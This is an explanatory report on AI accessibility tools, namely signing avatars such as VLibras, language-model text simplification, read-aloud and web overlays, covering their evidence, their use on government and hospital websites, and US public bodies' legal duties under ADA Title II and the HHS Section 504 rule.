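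The studies also pay less attention to low vision than their titles suggest. In Houle's survey, 30 of the 42 respondents were fully blind and could not benefit from larger text or stronger contrast. Houle doesn't report the answers of the 12 partially blind respondents separately. The popularity of larger text in Slovenia suggests that they could view a settings panel quite differently.

No comparable study followed people who use a switch, speech recognition or a keyboard because they can't use a mouse, even though vendors advertise keyboard repairs for them. None looked separately at people who are both deaf and blind, who may read a page entirely through a braille display and would not hear an overlay's spoken prompts. None covered deaf people or people with dyslexia or cognitive disabilities either, although many panels include settings meant for them.

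## Do AI sign language and plain-language settings help the people they are meant for?

Signing avatars, text simplification and read-aloud functions probably help some deaf people and some people who read with difficulty, but the evidence for each is thin. An avatar is an animated figure that signs the page's text, a simplification tool rewrites the text in plainer words, and a read-aloud function speaks it. None of these tools repairs the page's code. In the most favourable test of an avatar, deaf people who watched it answered three times as many questions correctly as those who had captions, but the avatar's developers ran that test, in 2012. A large trial of simplification found a small gain among readers in general.

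### How VLibras turns text into signs

VLibras, the main public example of a signing avatar, is a free tool that translates Portuguese into Libras, the Brazilian sign language. The Federal University of Paraíba develops it with the Brazilian government. Since 2019 it has been on every government website that carries the standard federal toolbar, and more than 120,000 websites now have it, according to Macêdo, Germano and colleagues in *Hand-Speaking Technology*. Visitors open it with a button and click on text, which the avatar signs in a small window.

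Macêdo and colleagues count about 40 million accesses and 100,000 translations a day, or one translation for every 400 accesses. The access count probably includes every time the button loads on a page, mostly for hearing visitors, so this ratio doesn't show how many deaf visitors use the tool.

*Enhancing Portuguese Sign Language Animation with Dynamic Timing and Mouthing* (2023) explains that systems of this kind have two components. A translator converts the text into glosses, written labels that each stand for one sign, and an avatar performs the signs in that order. For "she likes chocolate", the glosses would be SHE LIKE CHOCOLATE.

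VLibras uses AI to translate. Macêdo and colleagues mention 90,000 sentences in connection with its training, presumably as examples for the translator to learn from. The signs come from a dictionary of more than 21,000 entries. If the system finds no sign for a word, the avatar fingerspells it, forming each letter with its hand. The software also has to create the movements between signs, and clumsy transitions can make a sentence harder to follow.

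### Why grammar and faces are difficult

A row of glosses leaves out much of what a signer expresses through space. Signers can assign a person to a point in front of them and refer back to that person by pointing there. Some verbs move between these points. Oliveira, Gediel and Pires (2021), in *A tradução da plataforma governamental VLibras e a acessibilidade de surdos*, give the Libras verb "help" as an example. The direction of the hand shows who helps whom, so a single sign can mean "I help you". If an avatar always makes the sign in the same direction, the viewer has to work out from context who is helping whom.

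Signers also convey meaning with their faces. In many sign languages, the eyebrows can turn a statement into a question. Signers also use mouthing, which means forming a spoken word with the lips while making the sign. In German Sign Language, the signs for "Hanover" and "blue" are identical without mouthing, as Wasserroth, Kojic and colleagues (2025) found when they tested an avatar that didn't move its lips. In tests of Portuguese Sign Language, people understood an avatar better when it used mouthing. *Artificial Intelligence Driven Sign Language Interpreting Avatars* (Oncins, July 2026) still described sign language interpretation as "a major challenge" for AI.

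Linguists and interpreters have found serious faults in VLibras's grammar. Oliveira and colleagues used it to translate 3,405 words from two academic articles, one about a sign language poem and the other about the suspension of an electric racing car. The output mostly kept Portuguese sentence structure and relied heavily on fingerspelling. Academic prose is hard to translate, but official pages can be just as dense.

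In *Prescriptive and Semantic Analysis of an Automatic Sign Language Translation*, Silva, Sá and colleagues (2023) concluded, with the help of expert interpreters, that VLibras only puts some Libras signs into Portuguese structure and does not translate into Libras. The avatar paused excessively in long texts and fingerspelled words even when its dictionary contained signs for them.

These faults matter most to the people who need the tool most. A deaf person who reads Portuguese well can probably follow signing that uses Portuguese word order and fingerspelling, but could also have read the original page. Fingerspelling is little help to someone who knows little Portuguese, because it only spells out the Portuguese word letter by letter.

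Words with two meanings are another weakness. For *Evaluating Machine Translation Systems for Brazilian Sign Language*, Lima asked 30 interpreters to assess VLibras and two other Brazilian translators, HandTalk and Rybená, and found important limitations with such words and with some adverbs. The Portuguese word "banco", for instance, can mean a bank or a bench, so a claimant might see the sign for a bench in an instruction about where to collect a payment.

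### What deaf people understood

Expert ratings don't measure how much a deaf viewer understands despite the bad grammar. The best evidence on that is a 2012 test by LAVID, the university laboratory behind VLibras, described in its *Relatório de avaliação da solução VLibras pela comunidade surda* (2015). LAVID randomly divided 20 deaf people into two groups of ten. Both groups watched the same four videos twice, one group with the avatar and the other with Portuguese captions, and each person answered 16 questions.

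The avatar group got 79% of the answers right (127 of 160), and the caption group got 26% (41 of 160). The lowest score in the avatar group, 69%, was higher than all but one score in the caption group. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 20 people.

The avatar might not triple comprehension on a website, because visitors can reread a web page, whereas captions disappear after a few seconds. The participants also came from Libras courses at a disability centre and rated their own Libras highly. LAVID had no group with a human interpreter, so the test shows that the avatar was better than captions but not how close it came to a person. The software has also changed since 2012. Lima, Araújo and colleagues (2021), in *A machine translation mechanism of Brazilian Portuguese to Libras with syntactic-semantic adequacy*, added grammar rules to VLibras and report better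 results in tests with deaf and hearing users, but Silva and colleagues published their criticism two years later.

LAVID's test also shows why satisfaction surveys are weak evidence here. The caption group rated their own understanding at 3.7 out of 6 on average, although they got about three-quarters of the answers wrong. People's ratings were almost unrelated to their scores, with a correlation of 0.03.

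*Aceitação de tecnologia e validação de aplicativo para disseminar vídeos sobre prevenção*, by Tavares, Ramos and colleagues, describes an app they made with videos in which VLibras avatars sign advice on preventing breast and prostate cancer. Depending on the question, between 12 and 15 of the 19 deaf participants found it useful. But the researchers didn't test what people had learned from the videos, and they accepted only participants who could read Portuguese. They acknowledge that deaf people accept such videos more readily when a human translates them.

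Macêdo and colleagues ran the most recent test of the VLibras website tool in April and May 2025. They gave 15 people six tasks each, such as translating a news story on the education ministry's website and changing the avatar. The participants then filled in a standard usability questionnaire, on which a score below 68 suggests problems, and rated how natural the signing looked.

| Group (5 people each) | Tasks completed (of 30) | Usability score (of 100) | Natural signing, lowest to highest rating (of 5) |
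|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf, fluent in Libras | 25 | 54 | 2.4 to 3.6 |
| Hearing, no technical background | 25 | 84 | 3.0 to 4.4 |
| Hearing, technical background | 30 | 91 | 4.0 to 4.8 |

The deaf group completed as many tasks as the hearing people without a technical background but scored the tool 30 points lower, so the buttons alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Macêdo and colleagues suggest that deaf people judge the tool more critically because they use Libras every day. The group with the highest scores knew the least Libras, and three of its five members didn't understand it at all. A hearing web manager who tests the avatar before installing it may also be impressed without being able to tell whether the signing makes sense.

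Five people per group is enough to find faults in a design but not to measure satisfaction precisely. The tests also took place at LAVID, with an interpreter present, and didn't measure comprehension. They did reveal practical faults. Many participants didn't notice they could click on text to translate it, and visitors have to reopen the tool on each new page of a site. The deaf participants weren't hostile to the tool, and one called it very useful for the deaf community but said some signs needed work.

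Wasserroth and colleagues measured comprehension in *Evaluation of a Sign Language Avatar on Comprehensibility, User Experience & Acceptability*. Nine users of German Sign Language, most of them deaf, watched an avatar through augmented reality glasses as it signed announcements about late and cancelled trains. They then repeated what they had understood. On average they understood fewer than half of the parts of each sentence, such as a time or a place. Some mistook "13" for "3", and some missed the beginning because they were still looking at the menu.

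The German avatar played stored sentences, so live machine translation can't have caused these errors. The missing mouthing and unclear hand shapes are more likely causes. The percentage is approximate because the researchers scored the answers from interpreters' transcripts and had little sign language expertise of their own to check the scoring. It also can't be compared directly with LAVID's 79%, since repeating an announcement is a different task from answering questions about a video.

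### Where deaf organisations accept avatars

In a joint statement, the World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters (WFD and WASLI, 2018) accept signing avatars only for fixed, pre-recorded customer information, such as where to check in at a hotel or queue at a station. Deaf people must have advised on the signed sentences, and there must be no need for interaction. They are particularly concerned about the use of avatars for information that is "live, complex or of significant importance" to deaf people's lives, such as emergency announcements.

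VLibras doesn't fit the permitted uses well. It translates whatever text the visitor clicks on, so no deaf adviser has checked the result, and pages about benefits or hospital treatment are often complex and important. *Tradutores da língua de sinais e possibilidade de uso* (Lima, Garcia-Valcarcel Muñoz-Repiso and Meirinhos, 2026) gives an invented example of a patient whose sharp chest pain spreads to the arm. A translator might convey only "chest pain" and lose the sign of a possible heart problem. VLibras also works in only one direction, so a patient can't sign a question back.

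The statement dates from 2018, and avatars have improved since then. More recent objections are partly about money and who makes the decisions. A British Deaf Association discussion paper (2025) complains that people present AI as a benefit to deaf signers with little effective effort to involve them. Venade (2025) wrote *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* for the European Union of the Deaf. On a page about the publication, CNLSE, a Spanish sign language centre, warns that companies are offering avatars as a cheaper alternative to professional interpreters, and that this could weaken the already fragile status of sign languages.

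Interpreters object as well. In *Nota de repúdio à utilização de software de tradução automática* (2025), Brazil's interpreters' federation, Febrapils, condemned the use of automatic translation at a congress on rare diseases. Interpreters have jobs to protect, but they are also among the few hearing people who can judge the translations.

The case for avatars rests on the shortage of interpreters. Germany has around 850 for about 80,000 people, according to figures that Wasserroth and colleagues cite. No public body could have interpreters sign every page, so for many pages the realistic alternative to an avatar is written text alone. But a hospital could film a person signing its instructions for booking an appointment and use the video until the instructions changed. An avatar is easier to defend for a minor notice that would otherwise have no signed version than as a replacement for that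 video.

### How a language model simplifies a page

Text simplification is for people who can see or hear a text but have trouble understanding it. They include people with intellectual disabilities, aphasia (difficulty with language, often after a stroke) or low literacy, and people still learning the language. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes simplified language as crucial for people with intellectual disabilities.

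A simplification tool sends the page's text to a language model with an instruction such as "use short sentences and common words". The model writes a new text, choosing each word based on what is likely to follow from the original, the instruction and the words it has already written. This process can leave out conditions stated in the original. Exceptions and limits are especially likely to be lost because they make sentences long.

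A medicine leaflet might contain the sentence "One tablet may be taken every six hours as required, up to a maximum of four tablets in 24 hours." A model could shorten it to "Take one tablet every six hours. Take four tablets a day." This is easier to read, but it turns an upper limit into an instruction. A patient who followed it would keep taking four tablets a day after the pain had stopped.

A readability score would not detect the mistake. One common formula, Flesch Reading Ease, gives higher scores to easier texts:

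206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

The original has 20 words and about 28 syllables in one sentence, and scores about 68. The rewrite has 11 words and about 14 syllables in two sentences, and scores about 94. The rewrite is dangerous, but it gets the better score because the formula counts words and syllables. An expert comparing the two texts would probably notice the error, but couldn't say how well a person with aphasia would understand either.

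### Tests of simplified text

In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), researchers at Google randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original or simplified texts and then answer multiple-choice questions. The 31 texts covered six areas, including biomedical research, law and finance. Readers of the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher. Both groups scored lower when they couldn't look back at the text, but the gain from simplification was still about four points.

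This is good evidence that simplification can help people understand difficult texts, though the effect is small. Google designed its method to lose as little information as possible, and a website's "simplify" button may lose more. An average score can also hide a serious error. If a simplified leaflet makes nine facts clearer but gets the maximum dose wrong, its readers may still score higher on the test.

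The trial's results are for readers in general and don't establish the effect on people with intellectual disabilities, aphasia or low literacy. These people might gain more than other readers because they have more trouble with the original, or less if the simplified version is still too hard for them or they are less likely to notice a mistake. A result for one of these groups also wouldn't establish the effect on the others. Someone with aphasia may know all about their medicine and still struggle with a sentence, while someone with an intellectual disability may need an explanation of what the medicine is for, which makes the text longer.

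It matters a great deal whether anyone reads a public body's simplified text before the public does. German federal bodies must explain the main content of their websites in Leichte Sprache, a form of German with strict rules for people who find reading difficult. An editor can have a language model draft the text, then correct it and test it with its intended readers. Inclusion Europe, which represents people with intellectual disabilities and their families, asks writers of easy-to-read texts to involve these readers. A button that rewrites the page on demand skips the correction and the testing, and two patients who press it may get different instructions.

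### What read-aloud can and can't do

Read-aloud avoids these mistakes because it doesn't change the wording. It suits people who can see and navigate the page but have trouble turning letters into words, such as many people with dyslexia or low literacy. It can also help people who understand a second language better when hearing it than when reading it. It does much less for someone who doesn't know a term like "means-tested", since hearing the term doesn't explain it.

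Some of the blind and visually impaired people in the Slovenian study chose to use the voice, but that doesn't show whether they understood more, or how well it would serve people with dyslexia. A useful test would have dyslexic readers find the same information on similar pages with and without the voice, and compare their answers as well as their opinions.

Read-aloud can't replace a screen reader. A blind visitor usually needs a screen reader to find the button that starts it. It reads out the text of the page, but generally doesn't let the visitor jump between headings or announce that a box is ticked or a menu is open. On a booking form, it might read "Appointment date" without announcing which field the patient is in or what they have just typed. Like the rest of a settings panel, it works only on the website, so it can't read out a confirmation that arrives in an email program.

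## How are the tools used on government and health websites, and what was found there?

Overlays run on about 2% of all websites, but nobody seems to have counted them on government or health websites. In an article for the Law Office of Lainey Feingold, Alison Walden and Matt Vitale report that overlays on US state websites left existing faults in place and sometimes broke parts of the site. Audits of hospital and health-authority websites have found faults on most of them, but the audits didn't measure how overlays affect those websites.

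### How many public websites have an overlay

The HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac, which has the best independent figures, found overlays on about 2% of desktop sites. In 2022 the highest share in any popularity group was 1.3%, so their use has grown slowly. UserWay, accessiBe, AudioEye and EqualWeb dominate.

Only two of the 1,000 most visited sites (0.2%) used an overlay. The HTTP Archive takes this as a sign that well-resourced organisations are moving away from overlays, but one year's figure can't establish that, since most of these organisations may never have used one.

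The Almanac's section on government websites doesn't count overlays. The US Department of Justice estimates that 91,489 state and local bodies run 109,893 websites. About 2,200 of these websites would have an overlay if overlays were as common on them as on desktop sites in general, and about 220 would if overlays were as rare as on the busiest sites. Both numbers are guesses, but the higher one is probably better because many of the bodies are small towns and districts whose websites get little traffic.

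A proper count of the websites that use overlays shouldn't be difficult. In *Accessibility Statements*, mgifford (2026) scanned 65,693 US federal and state web pages for a link to an accessibility statement and found one on 41.3% of the pages that loaded. A similar scan could look for overlay vendors' scripts, though it might miss products that other companies sell under their own names.

Individual examples are easier to find. WMTips, which tracks the technologies websites use, lists UserWay on the sites of Indonesia's health ministry, the Indian state of Kerala and the Pakistani province of Punjab. Such lists can be out of date. Carleton University's *Overly overlaid with over promising* used the Cedars-Sinai hospital site as an example of one with an overlay, then added a note in April 2026 that the overlay was gone.

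### How vendors sell to governments and hospitals

Vendors sell public bodies much the same product as they sell shops, with more emphasis on deadlines and documents. In *Web accessibility built for government & the people it serves*, accessiBe tells agencies "Deadlines have changed. Your accessibility gaps haven't." and warns of lawsuits, lost funding and damage to their reputation. The company says its tool still installs with one line of code and applies AI-powered fixes around the clock. Agencies can also buy PDF repairs, manual audits and tests by people who use assistive technology. If someone challenges the website, accessiBe offers a case manager and a consultation with a lawyer.

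Under a heading about healthcare, accessiBe writes that its AI engine optimises a website so that people with motor disabilities "can access all elements without a mouse". But W3C's community group rated this kind of repair, keyboard access, least suitable for automation. The company also states that 53% of public institutions are not on track to meet current requirements. It cites itself as the source and doesn't say how many institutions it asked.

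accessiBe also sells to companies that want government contracts. For them it prepares VPATs, standard forms in which a supplier describes how far its product meets accessibility requirements. A government buyer may therefore judge a supplier by a document that an overlay vendor helped to write.

Recite Me is more cautious. Its *Website Accessibility for US Healthcare Providers* offers the company's toolbar alongside a separate website checker and PDF tool, and states in its FAQ that tools give support but health organisations must still find and repair structural faults themselves. The text seems lightly adapted from a British version, since it promises American hospitals help with "CQC inspections", which England's care regulator carries out.

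### How accessible government websites are

Most published scans of government websites come from companies that sell accessibility products. Silktide's *15 Most Common Ways Government Websites Fail WCAG 2.1 AA* (2026) covers 4,718 American state, county and local sites. About 40% of government sites don't show keyboard users which link or button they have reached, and about 37% have headings with no text, according to Silktide's *15 most common accessibility failures on US Government websites*. AudioEye (2025) found keyboard faults on 51% of government pages and unclear links on 77%. Recite Me scanned the home pages of all 50 states, and none passed.

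The vendors' average error counts are also high. Route Fifty's *Government websites are littered with accessibility issues, research finds* (2025) gives AudioEye's average for government pages, and UserWay's *Digital accessibility crisis in state government websites* gives one for main pages. WebAIM, which doesn't sell an overlay, found far fewer errors on .gov home pages in 2025.

| Who counted | Which pages | Faults per page |
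|---|---|---|
| AudioEye (vendor) | Government pages | 307 |
| UserWay (vendor) | Main pages of 627 government sites | about 100 |
| WebAIM | Home pages with .gov addresses | 19.6 |

AudioEye's figure is nearly 16 times WebAIM's, partly because they count different things. The two also disagree about whether government websites are better or worse than others. Government sites did slightly worse than AudioEye's average of 297 for all pages, while .gov sites did much better than WebAIM's average of 51. The HTTP Archive also ranks .gov near the top. One possible reason for the disagreement is that many local governments don't use a .gov address, and their websites may be worse than the federal and state ones that do.

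A single fault is enough to fail a page, so the result for the 50 states is less dramatic than it sounds. Dutch government sites have averaged as much as 98% in the HTTP Archive's automated checks. But on the Dutch government's own dashboard, which tracks almost 9,000 websites and apps, only about 60% meet the legal requirements.

*Federal Accessibility*, a November 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that federal agencies were not consistently meeting disabled people's technology needs.

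### Too few people to make the repairs

The people responsible for making these websites accessible often work alone. In 2026, NASCIO, the association of US state chief information officers, surveyed all 40 known state accessibility officers, and 36 replied. *Here to Stay, Here to Grow* (Young-Gibson, 2026) reports that 57% of them have no team, which works out at 20 of 35, so one officer probably skipped the question. Two-thirds of the states have no dedicated accessibility budget, and 23% of the officers have no formal authority.

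The survey probably makes the situation look better than it is, because 16 of NASCIO's 56 member states and territories had no known accessibility officer and so could not answer. Local governments are likely to be worse off, and 53% of the responding states can't help them. In a separate survey of local officials by the software company CivicPlus and the research group CivicPulse, 41% named lack of staff time as an obstacle and 35% named lack of money, according to Route Fifty.

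The headline of Route Fifty's *States are mostly compliant with website accessibility rule, report finds* (2026) is more cheerful than the survey. Most officers described their state as "partially or mostly" compliant with the new federal rule, and they were much more positive about policies than about the websites themselves:

| Part of the work | States that call themselves fully or mostly compliant |
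|---|---|
| Statewide accessibility policy | 71% |
| Purchasing requirements | 66% |
| Staff training | 49% |
| Repairing documents | 31% |
| Repairing busy websites and services | 29% |

An overlay could at most help with the last row. It can't repair PDFs, the main type of document involved, so an agency that bought only an overlay would still have its whole backlog of documents to deal with. StateScoop reports that PDFs have been the slowest part of the work in Arizona.

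An officer with no team might still be tempted by the low price. UserWay's paid plans start at $490 a year, according to WMTips, and there is a free version. The NASCIO survey suggests a reason for demand, but it doesn't report how many states use overlays, so it can't show whether short-staffed states are the ones buying them.

About 20% of the states use AI to help meet the federal rule, and most of these rated it only moderately effective. That rating reflects the opinions of perhaps four or five officers. The most common use is automated testing, but states also use AI for captions and for suggesting code repairs, which a developer can check before the public sees them. The ratings therefore don't apply to overlays, which change the page without that check. In Georgia and Salt Lake City, new scanning tools help staff organise the work, but StateScoop notes that people still have to make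 the changes.

States also have limited ways to find out whether a product works. In Young-Gibson's report, 77% of states check suppliers' accessibility claims for themselves, most commonly by reading conformance reports, testing in-house or watching a demonstration. Only 20% test a product after awarding the contract. A demonstration is a poor way to judge an overlay, because the supplier can choose a page where it works. A state would learn more by testing the overlay on the state's own forms with a keyboard and a screen reader.

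### What Walden and Vitale found on state websites

In 2025, Walden and Vitale, both accessibility specialists, tested how well US state websites met accessibility standards and worked with assistive technology. Many sites had basic accessibility features, but menus and other important functions often failed with a keyboard or a screen reader. Links were unclear, form fields had missing or wrong labels, and some important information was only in inaccessible PDFs.

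Some of the states had installed overlays, so the researchers tested whether these made the websites more accessible. According to the Law Office of Lainey Feingold's summary, the overlay features did not solve the existing problems, and some made content harder to read or broke parts of the website.

The failures with keyboards and PDFs are to be expected from the laboratory evidence. It is unclear from the summary whether the overlays corrected any of the form labels, which were among their better repairs in Hartman and Gorichanaz's tests.

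The readability finding is evidence against the settings panel, which is meant to make pages easier to read. On a crowded government page, enlarged text may overlap or push a button out of view. Visitors can usually turn the feature off, but they first have to realise that it caused the problem.

The summary doesn't include the number of states that had overlays or the number of products the researchers tested, so it can't show how often the tools did damage or whether one product caused most of it. Walden and Vitale also have a professional interest in the result, and their host, Lainey Feingold, is a disability rights lawyer who calls overlays "a global threat to ethical disability inclusion in tech". Those interests are a reason to want the detailed results, although faults on public websites would be hard to invent because anyone can visit the sites. Walden and Vitale presented the wider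 research to other specialists in a webinar of the International Association of Accessibility Professionals on 24 March 2026 and at a conference that year.

A year after the tests, fewer states were using overlays, even though use had grown slightly across the web as a whole. The FTC's final order against accessiBe in April 2025 may have made states more wary, and some have had advice from their own specialists. Illinois DoIT, for example, tells agencies not to put overlays on state websites. But a state might also drop an overlay because a contract ended or because it rebuilt the site, so the decline alone doesn't show that the tools had failed.

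Mike Gifford, of the consultancy CivicActions, argues that the security and privacy problems of overlays are especially serious for governments. A script from another company, such as an overlay, can generally read whatever is on the page, including what a visitor types into a benefit claim. An agency that installs one therefore has to trust the vendor and its security with that information.

### What the hospital audits measured

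The hospital website audit most relevant to overlays touches on them only incidentally. In August 2022 the AHIMA Foundation, a charity of America's health information managers, and the research company Mathematica checked the home pages of 106 hospitals from the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. *The Critical Role of Web Accessibility in Health Information Access* (Krupa, Roark and Barrett, 2022) reports that 4.9% were compliant with WCAG 2.1, nearly 80% were "semicompliant" and 16.7% were noncompliant. The percentages fit 102 hospitals (5, 80 and 17) but not 106, so four home pages may be missing from the results.

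The researchers used accessScan, which they describe as a free online evaluation tool. It belongs to accessiBe, which has an interest in scans that find faults, since its page for governments invites visitors to enter a web address for a free check and offers to fix any problems found.

The good scores are more doubtful than the bad ones. Tribeca Skin Center found that accessiBe's free scan can pass a faulty website that has accessWidget on it. If any of the five compliant hospitals had the same widget, those hospitals' scores might show only that accessiBe's scanner passes accessiBe's own repairs. Krupa and colleagues don't say which hospitals had an overlay. They could have found out by checking each home page for the script, and then compared hospitals with and without an overlay.

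The general conclusion that most of the home pages had faults is safer. Slides by Krupa (2023) show that the team also counted errors with WAVE, which has no connection to accessiBe. Mathematica advises hospitals to follow any automated scan with a manual review. The label "semicompliant" is unhelpful because WCAG has no such category. The researchers warn that disabled patients will probably have trouble with a semicompliant website.

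Audits elsewhere that didn't use an overlay vendor's scanner had similar results. In *United by Hope, Divided by Access*, Dror, Morozov and colleagues (2021) used two automated tools to check the home pages of 174 national health authorities on three days in April 2020, when people were looking there for advice about COVID-19. They counted errors found by both tools only once. Only eight countries' pages had no errors, and 89% of the errors on the others broke level A criteria. NC State University researchers later checked American states' COVID-19 websites against what the university describes as a minimum level of accessibility, and many failed. In *Accessibility Analysis of Worldwide COVID-19-Related Information Portals*, the most common errors were again low contrast, missing alt text and unlabelled fields. Accessibility experts did that evaluation, and the researchers name the lack of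 disabled testers as a limitation.

*Evaluating hospital websites in Kuwait to improve consumer engagement* found that none of the websites passed WCAG 2.0 at level AA. An automated checker listed 3,034 definite errors, of which 1,776 (59%) were images without alt text. An overlay that gave every image a description could remove more than half of the definite errors. But the checker also listed 9,483 potential problems that it could not decide on its own, and it could not decide whether the new descriptions were right either.

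No published study seems to compare a hospital website or patient portal with and without an overlay. A hospital that asks a vendor for evidence from another hospital will therefore probably get a customer's testimonial or an automated accessibility score.

### What patients have trouble with

Alongside the audit, the AHIMA Foundation surveyed older adults and disabled people about using health websites. Their answers suggest which problems an overlay could address, but the survey didn't include questions about overlays. Krupa and colleagues quote individual answers without saying how common each problem was.

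One patient could not make the text on a health system's website large enough to read, even with a magnifying glass, and wrote that a digital magnifier on the site would have helped. This is the best argument for a settings panel in the health research. Browsers can already enlarge a page, but this patient evidently didn't know how or found that it wasn't enough. A visible button for enlarging the text might have solved the problem.

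Other patients described faults that a settings panel would not fix. One gave up after waiting on the phone for more than an hour and tried the hospital's online portal, where the calendar for choosing a date worked only with a mouse. Another received test results as charts and tables that a screen reader could not read, or as untagged PDFs. A new parent could not read the printed discharge papers and prescriptions, and could not access them through the portal either.

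Several people said they needed someone else's help. This matters more on a patient portal than on a shop's website, because the relative or neighbour who helps also sees the test results. One patient praised the website of the US health service for veterans because it worked well with the assistive software they already had.

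## Does installing such a tool meet a public body's legal duties?

Installing an overlay does not by itself meet a public body's legal duties in the United States or the European Union. The law in both places does not ban overlays, but it requires the website to meet an accessibility standard and makes the public body responsible if the website fails, whatever the vendor promised. An overlay that repaired every remaining fault would help a public body comply, but no test so far has found one that does.

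### The rule for American states, counties and towns

Title II of the ADA prohibits state and local governments from discriminating against disabled people, but it had no technical standard for websites until 2024. The US Department of Justice first consulted the public about one in 2010, dropped the plan in 2017 and revived it in 2023. The rule it published on 24 April 2024 adopted WCAG 2.1 at level AA.

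The rule applies to web pages and apps that a public body offers "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements", a phrase repeated in the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026). A town is therefore legally responsible for its pages after an overlay changes them. If the overlay's script gives an appointment field the wrong name, the town is as responsible as if its own staff had made the mistake.

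### Why critics and defenders cite the same passage

Nearly a dozen commenters on the draft rule asked the department to address overlays. In the explanation published with the final rule, the department noted the concerns but took no position on particular technologies. According to W3C's *U.S. Attorney-General on Overlays*, a post by the community group that began as the Overlay Community Group, the department is concerned with whether the result is accessible. The group, which has corporate members, was pleased that the department cited its draft inventory of overlay functions, but the citation is in a footnote and isn't an endorsement.

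As defenders of overlays say, the rule doesn't prohibit them or require a county to repair its source code. But critics are also right that a county gets no credit for installing one. If a keyboard user can't operate the calendar on a form, the form fails with or without an overlay. A vendor misleads buyers about the passage only when it presents permission to use a tool as proof that the tool works.

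The department based its original deadlines partly on the belief that better technology had become available. When it postponed them in 2026, it wrote that generative AI and other advanced tools could not yet reliably repair large amounts of inaccessible content. The department cites no tests for this, and the closest support it mentions is a congressman's letter about science and mathematics materials. It also needed to justify the delay. Still, a county that relied on an AI overlay alone would be trusting a kind of technology that the rule's federal enforcer has called unreliable.

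### The new deadlines, and the plans to weaken the rule

The department postponed the deadlines on 20 April 2026, four days before the first. It used an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and invites comments afterwards. In May the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did the same for its own web rule, which covers organisations it funds.

| Who must meet WCAG 2.1 AA | Original date | Current date |
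|---|---|---|
| State and local bodies with a population of 50,000 or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller local bodies, and special districts of any size | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |
| HHS-funded organisations with 15 or more employees | 11 May 2026 | 11 May 2027 |
| HHS-funded organisations with fewer than 15 employees | 10 May 2027 | 10 May 2028 |

Universities, school associations and the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy complained to the government about the cost and the lack of staff. The Justice Department found their complaints compelling and concluded that it had underestimated the burden. The evidence on cost is mixed. A National Association of Counties survey, which only 18 counties answered, found that the department's original cost estimates were accurate or even too high, although they still exceeded what the counties had budgeted.

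Disability organisations opposed any delay. The National Federation of the Blind argued that the rule was already a compromise after 14 years of consultation. The department acknowledged that during the extra year, disabled people may have to ask for accessible versions of documents and wait for them.

The postponement changed only the dates. The law firm Reed Smith, in its briefing *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA*, advises public bodies and their contractors to keep working towards the standard. The ADA's general ban on discrimination applies in the meantime.

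The rule could still change. The Federal Register's *Unified Agenda* (2025), a list of planned federal regulations, included a review of the web rule in September 2025. The review was to consider whether parts of the rule could be made "less costly", according to LFLegal's *Title II action needed* (2026). Nakata's *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026* (2026) reports that the plan was still on the department's agenda of 14 August 2026, with the wording changed to "less burdensome". The August agenda entry also mentions extending the deadlines, so it may have been partly out of date when it appeared.

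The National Association of Counties supports cheaper compliance in *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (2026). The SBA Office of Advocacy goes much further in *Advocacy recommends that DOJ withdraw ADA accessibility rule for small governments* (2026), arguing that the Department of Justice had no authority to issue the rule. But on 2 November, Sims still treated the new dates as binding and called the timeline tight in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement* (2026).

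Withdrawing the rule would remove WCAG as the fixed test, but the ADA's ban on discrimination would remain because it is in the statute. A public body with an overlay would then have no clear standard to cite, and a blind resident who couldn't use its website could still sue.

### Hospitals and clinics

The HHS rule is based on Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which prohibits disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) lists among the recipients state and local governments, universities, child welfare organisations and health providers, from large hospital systems to small clinics. The rule therefore covers private hospitals that take HHS funds.

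The number of employees affects the deadline but not the standard. If a clinic with 15 employees requires patients to book vaccinations online, a blind patient must be able to book with a screen reader from 11 May 2027. A clinic with 14 employees has another year to comply.

Many public health services must follow both the Justice Department's ADA rule and the HHS rule. Suppose a county of 30,000 people runs a health department with 40 employees and HHS funding. The ADA rule gives the county until April 2028, but the health department's website has to meet the HHS deadline in May 2027. An agency that checked only the ADA date could miss the HHS deadline by almost a year.

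HHS describes the two rules as substantially similar, so the same reasoning about overlays should apply to both. A hospital has to show that its pages meet WCAG 2.1 AA, and proof that it bought a vendor's tool isn't enough.

One online mental health provider told the government that the HHS rule would cost a lot "without providing any material benefits". HHS disagreed, pointing out that a disabled person who can't use a telehealth website is denied care.

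Even accessiBe, a leading overlay vendor, tells health organisations in *HHS extends the Section 504 deadline* that their legal obligation "remains fully in effect". It advises them to audit their websites, evaluate their suppliers and document their progress. This is sound advice, and following it takes much more work than installing an overlay.

### Can a page conform after a script has changed it?

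In principle it can. WCAG applies to the page as the browser presents it, including any changes made by scripts, and many ordinary websites build most of their content with scripts. If an overlay gave the hospital's booking page the right label, alt text and contrast every time the page loaded, and the page had no other failures at level A or AA, it would conform even though its source code was still faulty.

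The legal position is different if the tool repairs the page only after the visitor acts. If the text stays grey until a patient opens the settings panel, the page fails WCAG when it loads. Under WCAG, the hospital could still count the adjusted page as a "conforming alternate version", an accessible equivalent that visitors can reach from the faulty page.

The Justice Department's 2024 rule largely prevents American public bodies from relying on alternate versions of their web pages. In explaining the rule, the department allows such versions only where technical or legal limits make it impossible to make the page itself accessible. A new kind of virtual reality that nobody yet knows how to make accessible would qualify, but a town whose web developer lacks training would not. Darkening grey text takes a small change to the page's styling, so a town could hardly claim that it was impossible.

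The department worried about separate and unequal websites, where the version for disabled people falls out of date or lacks features. Some commenters replied that companies could now supply versions that look identical but have accessible code underneath, which sounds much like an overlay. The department kept the limit, but a town may still offer a settings panel in addition to a page that already conforms.

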